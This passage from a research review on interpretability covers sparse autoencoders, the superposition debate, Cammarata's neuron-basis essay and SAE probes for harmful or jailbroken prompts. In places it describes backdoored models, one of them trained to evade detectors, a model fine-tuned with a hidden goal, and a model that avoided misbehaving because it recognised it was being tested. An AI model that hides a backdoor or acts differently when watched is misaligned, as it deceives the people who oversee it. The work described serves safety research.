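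The method detected backdoors in language models very well. One model misbehaved only if the user's biography implied they were a software engineer. On this model, the method had an AUROC of 0.98, while four detectors that use activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, the method scored 1.00 and the best of the others scored 0.91. Keenan and colleagues also report that the method can separate the two personas in quirky models. It requires much more computation than reading activations, so they suggest running a monitor that needs less computation first and using this method to confirm its alarms. The method also needs trusted examples on which the model's mechanisms, and not just its answers, are known to be normal.

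These results suggest that EleutherAI was right to wait for a new approach before continuing, but they don't solve Christiano's problem with new situations. The method also separates images of an unfamiliar kind from ordinary ones, which Keenan and colleagues count as a success. In the vault, an honest but unfamiliar defence might set off the same alarm. A backdoor benchmark won't reveal this weakness if every unusual mechanism in it is bad. EleutherAI's move from easy to hard questions was a mild test for it, because detectors had to accept normal behaviour on unfamiliar questions. A stronger test would include harmless behaviour that relies on a new mechanism, and count every alarm about it as an error. Engineers could build that test now, without waiting for ARC to define what counts as a reason.

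## Dictionary learning: the superposition theory and the decision to scale

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network by finding its working parts and tracing how they connect. The obvious part to start with is the neuron, a unit that combines its inputs into a single output number. Around 2020, a group at OpenAI that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata studied the neurons of InceptionV1, a 2014 network that classifies photographs. Many of these neurons detected one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a particular angle. But one, labelled 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

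A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. Language models seemed to have far more such neurons than InceptionV1. One neuron in a small model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who sees it fire can't tell which of these it has detected. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemanticity as a significant barrier to the original project.

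The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. Each concept, or feature, has its own direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. A space with 500 dimensions can hold only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. Using these extra directions causes some interference, because each feature's direction overlaps slightly with many others.

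Polysemantic neurons don't prove that superposition is happening. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise, and the simplest needs only two neurons and two features. If the first feature raises both neurons equally, and the second raises one neuron and lowers the other by the same amount, then both neurons respond to both features. But the two features' directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other.

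### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted an unambiguous example of superposition, so they built a network whose features they chose themselves. Its input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

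- Compression: h = Wx
- Recovery: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)
- Loss: the sum over features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Without the ReLU, the network always kept the m most important features and dropped the others, however sparse they were. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always present. But when the features were usually zero, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, the overlapping directions first formed opposite pairs, then more complicated shapes.

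With five features and two dimensions, the directions can be drawn on paper. The network stored the two most important features at right angles when the features were dense, and all five as the points of a pentagon when each was zero 90% of the time.

The pentagon works because of the ReLU and the bias b. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so each feature spills over onto its two neighbours with a strength of cos 72°, or 0.31. Its effect on the other two is negative. Suppose the squared length of each direction is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45. A feature that appears alone with a value of 1 produces 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 at its own output. Its neighbours get 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the ReLU sets the two negative outputs to zero as well. The recovery fails when two features appear together:

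| Features present, each with value 1 | Recovered values of features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the network loses both features and outputs one that isn't there. Whether the pentagon is worth using depends on how often this happens. If the features are equally important and each is present 10% of the time, two or more coincide in 8% of inputs. The average error is then 0.11, compared with 0.27 for storing two features perfectly and using the average for the other three. If each feature is present half the time, the pentagon's error rises to 1.51, compared with 0.75 for storing only two features.

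Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might likewise be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. That would explain polysemantic neurons, and it would mean that the features people want to read are still in the activations, in directions nobody has identified. But they acknowledged that it was very unclear which of their findings would generalise to real networks.

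The features in the artificial data were sparse, varied in importance and outnumbered the network's dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues expected of real features. They were also independent of one another. A real image model can save neurons by using one for both cars and trucks, which look alike, but no feature in the artificial data resembled any other. The experiment therefore showed that a network can pack unrelated features together, but not that neuron 4e:55 was an example of this.

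### From avoiding superposition to undoing it

If superposition makes networks hard to interpret, one remedy is to train networks without it. Anthropic tried this first, in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), which replaced a language model's usual activation function with one called SoLU. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight. Softmax gives most of the weight to the largest inputs, so if two neurons have inputs of 4 and 1, their outputs are 3.81 and 0.05. This weakens features spread thinly over many neurons, which should encourage the model to give each feature its own neuron.

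In a quick human evaluation, the share of neurons that seemed easy to interpret rose from about 35% to 60%, with little loss in performance. However, the model performed well only with an extra normalisation step after SoLU, and that step can amplify small values again. Anthropic warned that the change might have made some features more readable by hiding others. It later found that models could have polysemantic neurons even when they were trained so that superposition was impossible, because the ordinary training loss was lower when a neuron represented several features imperfectly than when it represented one well. This was a reason to give up on the architectural remedy and an early sign that superposition wasn't the only cause of polysemanticity.

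The other remedy is to leave the network alone and find its feature directions afterwards. If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, recovering the list is a dictionary-learning problem, which neuroscientists had studied since the 1990s. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) solves it approximately with a small neural network trained on a large collection of activations. In the version that Anthropic used, x is now an activation from the model under study, and the autoencoder computes:

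- Feature strengths: f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)
- Reconstruction: x̂ = W_d f + b_d
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The columns of W_d are the dictionary, and there are usually many more of them than there are numbers in x. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises the total strength of the features used.

Suppose the dictionary contains the pentagon's five directions, each with length 1, and the activation is exactly the second. The autoencoder can reconstruct it perfectly from that item alone, at strength 1, or from the first and third items, at strength 1.62 each. The penalty is λ for the single item and 3.24λ for the pair, so it makes training favour the single item.

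The same preference can produce a wrong answer. If features 1 and 3 are both present at a strength of 1, their sum points along feature 2's direction with a length of 0.62. The sparsest explanation is then feature 2 alone, even though it is absent. Such coincidences should be much rarer in spaces with thousands of dimensions, but an SAE still relies on only a few features being present at a time. Its loss also doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the dictionary, so researchers have to check that separately.

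### The results of 2023

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested SAEs on artificial activations they had created from known features. With suitable settings, an SAE recovered the features.

Prototypes on language models followed within a year. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They compared the results with other ways of dividing up activations, using a scoring method OpenAI had published that May. One language model writes a short description of what activates a feature. A model then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to each word of a new text, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real values. SAE features scored higher than neurons, random directions and directions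 found by standard statistical methods. SAEs worked best on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, and less reliably on neurons.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a lay account of the experiment, gives the dictionary sizes as roughly 2,000 to 100,000 features. The features included ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and the text encoding base64. A human rater who didn't know which items were neurons scored how well a single explanation fitted each item, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

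The researchers also replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model continue. This preserved 79% of the neurons' contribution to the model's performance, measured against switching them off. Larger dictionaries preserved more, but they also produced different features. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, whereas a larger one had three, including one for digits and another for letters. So the method didn't determine how many features the model had.

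### Calling it an engineering problem

In October 2023 Olah wrote on Twitter that a year earlier superposition had been his biggest reason to fear that mechanistic interpretability would hit a dead end. He now considered it "primarily an engineering problem", hard but with less fundamental risk. Anthropic and other groups later trained much larger SAEs on much larger models.

The evidence for the decision to scale was good for such an early idea. The superposition theory had predicted that models contain interpretable directions even where individual neurons are uninterpretable, and two independent teams had found such directions in their models using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method derived from the theory. Testing whether SAEs could also find concepts that matter for safety, such as deception, required a more capable model, because a one-layer model is too small to have a concept of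 deception.

One sceptic, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, argued in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 discussion with Neel Nanda and others, that existing explanations accounted for too little of what models do. A small drop in measured performance can hide a large drop in ability. Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a language model's loss falls roughly with the 0.05 power of its training compute. By that rule, if replacing part of a model with an explanation raises its loss by 5%, the modified model predicts text about as well as one trained with 2.7 times less compute. The lost abilities may well be the rare and sophisticated ones that safety researchers care about.

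Neither team had yet compared its features with a linear probe on a practical task, such as recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar text. A pilot would have taken little work, since linear probes had existed for seven years and Cunningham and colleagues had already trained SAEs on models of moderate size. Nobody knew what the unexplained 21% contained. The comparison with neurons was also an easier test for the features than it looked, because a model with only 512 neurons has to use each one for many purposes, and neurons in a larger model might be more specialised.

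Olah's phrase "engineering problem" combined several claims, some much better supported than others. By then it was reasonable to believe that SAEs could produce readable features and that the next obstacle was making them larger. There was much weaker evidence that superposition was why neurons looked unreadable, and almost none that the features would be useful. Training a large SAE was justified as an experiment on these questions, but a funder who heard the phrase might have assumed they were already settled.

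### Cammarata's rereading

Three years later, Cammarata, one of the theory's originators, rejected it. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. On 15 October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay he presented as a working hypothesis. He argues that the field misread its classic evidence and that people can study neurons directly, without training a second network to untangle them.

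The essay's best-known example is neuron 4e:55. After seeing its grid of cat and car images hundreds of times, Cammarata wondered for a few seconds what the images might have in common and noticed a V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. *what are polysemantic neurons*, a typical older explainer, says researchers had looked for a unifying concept this way and found that such neurons respond only to cats and cars. If the new observations are right, that search missed something fairly obvious. However, Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature.

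Cammarata also withdrew the circuit used to introduce superposition in 2020. In that circuit, a feature for cars seemed to spread over a set of neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata says no later layer reads that combination of neurons. He never saw another example, and to his knowledge nobody has published one.

More informative evidence comes from networks that Cammarata trained himself. InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. When he trained a network of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will use the same neuron for unrelated things. He found instead that neurons in smaller networks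 represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had neurons for many specific kinds.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it an arbitrary mixture. Another neuron, in a frontier language model, fired on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

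These examples are persuasive about the neurons they describe, but a clever observer can find something in common between almost any two things. A description is more credible if it predicts responses that weren't used to write it. The V-shape description passes this test, since it implies that the neuron should respond to other pointed objects but not to a snail's shell.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are different measurements

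Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2–4%. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's output range. Neurons in recent language models can have large outputs in either direction, and the audit judged the two ends separately. News reports compare the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, a project Cammarata had started. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* also gives a newer estimate for GPT-2 XL.

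| Result | Model | What researchers counted | What qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons | Neurons | GPT-4's short description predicted the activations with a score above 0.7 |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL, a random sample of 500 | Neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with related offshoots |

The 2023 study measured whether an AI system could predict a neuron's behaviour from one short description. A score of 0.7 means that the predictions account for roughly half of the variation in the neuron's activations. A neuron with a single clear job could fail because GPT-4 described it badly or mispredicted how strongly it would activate. The 2026 audits used a more lenient test, counting how many jobs a neuron has. The test was also more lenient because it counted poles rather than neurons. A neuron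 that detects French text at one end and tax law at the other counts as two successes, but most people would call it polysemantic. The commentator thezvi, who thinks the work is a solid contribution, stresses that it does not show a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

The 70% figure at least holds the model constant, which suggests that better tools and a different standard account for much of the increase, and newer models for at most a modest part. A stricter comparison would apply the 2023 score to new descriptions of the same GPT-2 XL neurons.

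Cammarata acknowledges that the proportion depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. A neuron for the ship *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. He included a number partly because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay was too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

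Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. Hindustan Times reports his worry that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Cammarata replies, in effect, that each neuron someone understands constrains the explanations of the neurons around it, so the work gets easier as it progresses. He calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

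### Checking the neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published on 10 November. They studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results don't directly confirm the 90%. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the model's main group of neurons on every input, its loss rose by 2.9%. They concluded that weak activations, which are the hardest to describe, usually matter little. By the rule of thumb I applied to SAEs, though, a 2.9% rise is like training with 1.8 times less compute, so the weak activations still contribute to the model's performance.

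AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a second model used them to predict which passages would make a neuron fire. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison because random text rarely has anything to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the model predicted a neuron's strong activations word by word. Substituting these predictions for the real values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the others, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

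*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In at most about 1% of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though its output serves one simple function. Both descriptions are accurate, so part of the dispute is about whether a neuron's "meaning" should refer to its inputs or its output.

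All this evidence depends on the texts that researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what was in Goodfire's dataset and suggests testing gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. These are the important cases for safety, because a description that works on ordinary web pages may fail on the inputs that make a model misbehave.

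### What remains of the case for dictionaries

Even if neurons are free of superposition, it could still occur elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream requires much more compression. In GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons write to a stream of only 1,600 numbers. Linsefors also argues that overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference. The individual numbers in the stream have no special status, so researchers can't read them as they might read neurons. They still need a way to find directions in the stream, and an SAE is one candidate.

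Cammarata's argument therefore weakens the case for training SAEs on neurons, as in *Towards Monosemanticity*, more than the case for training them on the residual stream, as in Cunningham and colleagues' work. It also doesn't show that the features SAEs found were illusory. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that SAEs found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set researchers had identified among the network's neurons. A network can have readable neurons and also contain useful directions that no single neuron represents.

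Readable neurons should be judged by the same tests. In their second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models' behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. These are respectable results for a method that needs no training.

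When the decision to scale was made in 2023, a whole family of projects assumed superposition in neurons, and rechecking that assumption would have taken far less work than training large dictionaries. A few researchers could have spent a month trying to explain the most famous polysemantic neurons without superposition, or retrained InceptionV1 with a better architecture. Some of the later evidence needed AI agents and models that didn't exist yet, but someone could have found the V shape just by looking at the pictures again.

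## Dictionary learning: what scaled sparse autoencoders could and could not do

In 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind showed that they could train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on large language models and that many of the SAEs' features were readable. Researchers didn't learn how useful the features were until 2025, and the results were less encouraging.

### The dictionaries of 2024

Anthropic published first, in May. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model. They chose the residual stream because it is smaller than a layer of neurons, so training takes less compute, and the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted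 for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they did not activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Working features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The compute for a training run is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so doubling both takes four times as much compute. By running many smaller experiments, the team found that training loss fell along a predictable curve as compute increased, as long as the compute was divided well between features and steps. The team could therefore use the results of small runs to choose the settings for a large one. Anthropic did not disclose Sonnet's size.

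The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. Other features responded to security holes in code, deception, flattery and attempts to gain power. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these features, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, for which they trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. They also changed how the SAE is made sparse. Anthropic's training penalised the total strength of the active features, which weakens even the features that ought to be active. For example, if one feature at strength 1 would reconstruct an activation perfectly, a penalty of λ times the strength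 lowers the best value to 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 when λ = 0.2. OpenAI's version keeps the k strongest features for each activation and sets the others to zero. Researchers can choose k directly instead of adjusting λ to get the sparsity they want, and the reconstructions were more accurate for the same number of active features. Other changes to training left few dead features even in the largest dictionary.

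Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, so outside researchers could study features without paying to train their own. Each feature in these SAEs has its own threshold and outputs zero below it.

By the end of the year, the part of the problem that Olah had called engineering was largely solved.

### What the teams were measuring

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't count how many of them an SAE has found. They instead measured how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations and how few features it used. Both can be calculated automatically, and training already optimises them. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low training loss tended to have interpretable features, but they called the loss an imperfect measure and had little confidence that it was the best one.

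Reconstruction accuracy weights each part of an activation by its size, regardless of how much it matters to a user. If the direction that carries harmful intent accounts for 0.1% of the variance, an SAE could lose that direction completely and still score higher by reconstructing everything else slightly better.

The usual way of reporting accuracy also made SAEs look better than they were. A common score compares inserting the SAE's reconstruction into the model with deleting the activations altogether. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activations deleted and 2.5 with the reconstruction. The SAE scores 95% because it avoids 95% of the increase in loss that deletion causes, but the loss is still 25% higher than normal. If loss falls with roughly the 0.05 power of compute, the model now predicts text about as well as one trained with 1/87 of the compute.

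Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Leo Gao of OpenAI basically agreed, but also wanted researchers to judge SAEs by how well people could explain their features. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the conversion to compute was hard to do properly and added, "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality."

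Readability scores can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, imagined a dictionary in which most features each detect one pair of adjacent words, while a small fraction of unreadable features do nearly all the reconstruction. The average feature would still be very easy to explain. The researchers recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

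The same team tried to get rid of features that are active on more than about a tenth of tokens, since these often seem uninterpretable. The standard penalty depends only on average frequency, so it gives the same penalty to two features that are each active on 10% of tokens as to one at 19% and one at 1%. The team added a term for squared frequency, which penalizes the uneven pair more because its squares add up to 0.036 rather than 0.020. This largely eliminated the very frequent features and made reconstruction only slightly worse. But the team couldn't say whether the resulting SAEs were better. The penalty might have split each uninterpretable feature into several rarer ones that were just as uninterpretable, and the team hadn't tried the new SAEs on a practical task.

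### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues published the results of a practical test of SAEs in March 2025. They wanted a task that mattered to people outside interpretability, had an objective score, and might give SAEs an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. A prompt counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

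The researchers first predicted that a sparse probe, which uses only a few SAE features, would do better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary linear probe if the features matched the concepts that the model uses. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A sparse probe should be less likely to do so.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. The team disguised some of the harmful requests with four jailbreaks, such as instructions to play a role. It also made some prompts that looked harmful but were innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks. Their harmful-looking but innocent prompts asked the model to repeat a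 text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 features could, and it was nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. But it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

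The researchers then checked whether the SAEs' training data had put them at a disadvantage. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as prompts, without any of the model's own conversations. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half of the gap to the linear probe, and training new SAEs from scratch on conversations was no better.

Another experiment showed that the SAEs were losing information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. The score, presumably AUROC, fell by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution set, or 0.039 with the fine-tuned SAE. If it is AUROC, the original probe ranked a harmful prompt below a harmless one in about one out-of-distribution pair in a thousand, and the probe on the reconstruction did so in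 about one in twenty.

### What the result was evidence for

Smith and colleagues listed several explanations but couldn't tell which were right. Perhaps "harmful intent" is not a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would give a poor sparse probe. The SAE may have missed some relevant concepts or learned them badly. Or it may represent accidental patterns just as cleanly as real ones, so limiting the probe to a few features gives no protection against them. In hindsight, the team was unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have won.

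Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, pressed this point in a public exchange with the team. He argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, a question about classification that would remain open even if SAEs were perfect. He would have accepted a test in which people read the features and decide which ones the probe may use. Nanda replied that people want to detect harmful intent, so if probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason.

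Nanda's argument is stronger for a decision about investment, because a research lead assigning engineers needs to know what a tool can do for users and can leave the cause of a failure open for a while. Marks's objection matters more to someone deciding whether to fix SAEs or abandon them. The task was also limited because the linear probe scored 0.999, which left SAEs almost no room to do better. It could reveal a weakness in SAEs but hardly an advantage. The team says it would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close.

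*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found similar results. It tested SAE probes in conditions where SAEs ought to help: very few training examples, far more examples of one class than the other, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. Two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also took part in the Google DeepMind project, so this is not a fully independent confirmation.

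Smith and colleagues also cite a study by Bricken and others of biology-related misuse, in which SAE probes had a slight advantage because they took each feature's highest value across the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that attention probes, which can also collect information from many tokens, remove this kind of advantage in general.

SAEs might still be better for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared how readable SAEs were with how well they steered. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs, ignoring ties, the more readable one steered better about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest in very sparse SAEs and sometimes reversed in those with many active features. Improving readability would therefore usually improve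 steering a little, but readability would be a poor way to choose an SAE for steering. Anthropic has since looked for a better guide, and its May 2026 *Circuits Updates* reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

### What SAEs are good for

Even in the failed test, the SAE helped expose a flaw in the data. When the team looked for features that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one of the best was a feature for question marks, because Alpaca contained questions while all the harmful examples were instructions. A linear probe could have relied on question marks without anyone noticing. The team removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, which helped the linear probe too, so the published scores understate what the SAE contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by reading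 the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

SAEs have done best at finding things nobody expected. In one project supervised by Nanda's team, researchers using SAEs to study why models make up facts found features that were active when the model recognised a person or thing. Nobody had been looking for these features, so there was no labelled dataset for them. Strengthening or weakening them made the model invent answers to questions it would have declined, or decline questions it could answer.

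Auditing games test discovery more formally. Marks and others fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, then asked researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. SAEs helped, but the researchers also had the training data, which included a small share of obviously suspicious documents. Marks later acknowledged that searching the data by meaning was a good alternative. Google DeepMind doubts that such a search would work in a real case, where the evidence might not be in the data.

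Circuit tracing uses cross-layer transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. A transcoder approximates what a layer does to its input, whereas an SAE only describes an activation, so researchers can follow how one feature affects others in later layers. This work showed that a model was planning ahead without stating this in its output. The full diagrams are enormous, and a researcher who replied to Marks praised the team for pruning them and for accepting that people must sometimes correct the results by hand.

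Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where no data can isolate the unwanted behaviour. In an earlier experiment, a classifier meant to identify people's professions from their biographies also relied on gender. Marks and colleagues removed the features that looked related to gender, without any labelled examples of gender as a separate concept. In a later experiment, simply deleting gendered words gave good results, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks still thinks the approach could help where deleting words wouldn't, such as in telling whether a model reports what it believes or what it thinks a person believes, the problem ARC posed with its direct translator and human simulator. Another participant in the discussion doubted that suitable data would often be unavailable if researchers put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability.

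Anthropic still uses SAEs. Its June 2026 update calls them "a valuable tool" and introduces a new version that averages over turns of a conversation. But for discovery, SAEs now compete with the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which describe an activation in English. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Agents without the data can't search it by meaning, so this result is better evidence for the value of reading activations than the original auditing game provided.

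### A rule about usefulness

Google DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research in March 2025. It considered the harmful-intent test too weak to justify the change by itself, but other groups had also reported poor results on steering and on making models forget things, and most successes were in narrow or artificial settings. The team thought that if SAEs were a big advance, good uses should be easier to find. It still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring, but speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

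The project began with the hypothesis that if a method will eventually help with ambitious problems, it should let people do something new today, as shown by a fair comparison with well-implemented baselines. This works well as a general rule. A method that only comes close to the baseline can still pass if it works in a substantially different way, because it may make different mistakes.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) extended this approach to all the team's work. The team gave up near-complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. It now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. It develops more complicated methods only when those fail.

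Its leading example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model misbehaved 0% of the time, apparently because it could tell that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAE features did no better, although Google DeepMind's researchers say that a year earlier they would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier. (They also note that the direction might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of it, but they doubt this.)

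### The case for understanding everything

The case for more ambitious work starts with the limits of simple methods. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that people can discover jailbreaks only by trial and error. If they could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge it has. A probe trained on known jailbreaks cannot guarantee either, even if it scores well on two new ones.

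Some researchers hoped that SAEs would lead to "enumerative safety", in which people list everything a model represents and check the list for danger. This requires a complete and accurate dictionary, so the information missing from current SAEs is a much more serious problem for enumerative safety than for exploratory work. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the hope faded in 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different results, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature for God might respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection to God.

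Critics of the pragmatic approach don't think such setbacks justify judging research by its immediate uses. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that nobody could have predicted the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's work, least of all within ten years. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh wants researchers to commit to either understanding a model or improving a score, rather than compromise between the two. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and wants some of the field to continue it. But it argues that too many researchers already prefer such work, so the next person choosing a research direction should probably pick something more practical.

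The rule makes most sense as a condition for scaling a method. *Toy Models of Superposition* would have failed it in 2022, since nobody could do anything useful with five features in two dimensions, but the work cost little and led to a method worth testing. A company training dictionaries with millions of features can reasonably expect a practical result. Ambitious research at that point also needs a measure of progress. Bushnaq's conversion to lost compute would be a better measure than reconstruction error, because it shows roughly how much of the model's ability the explanation leaves out.

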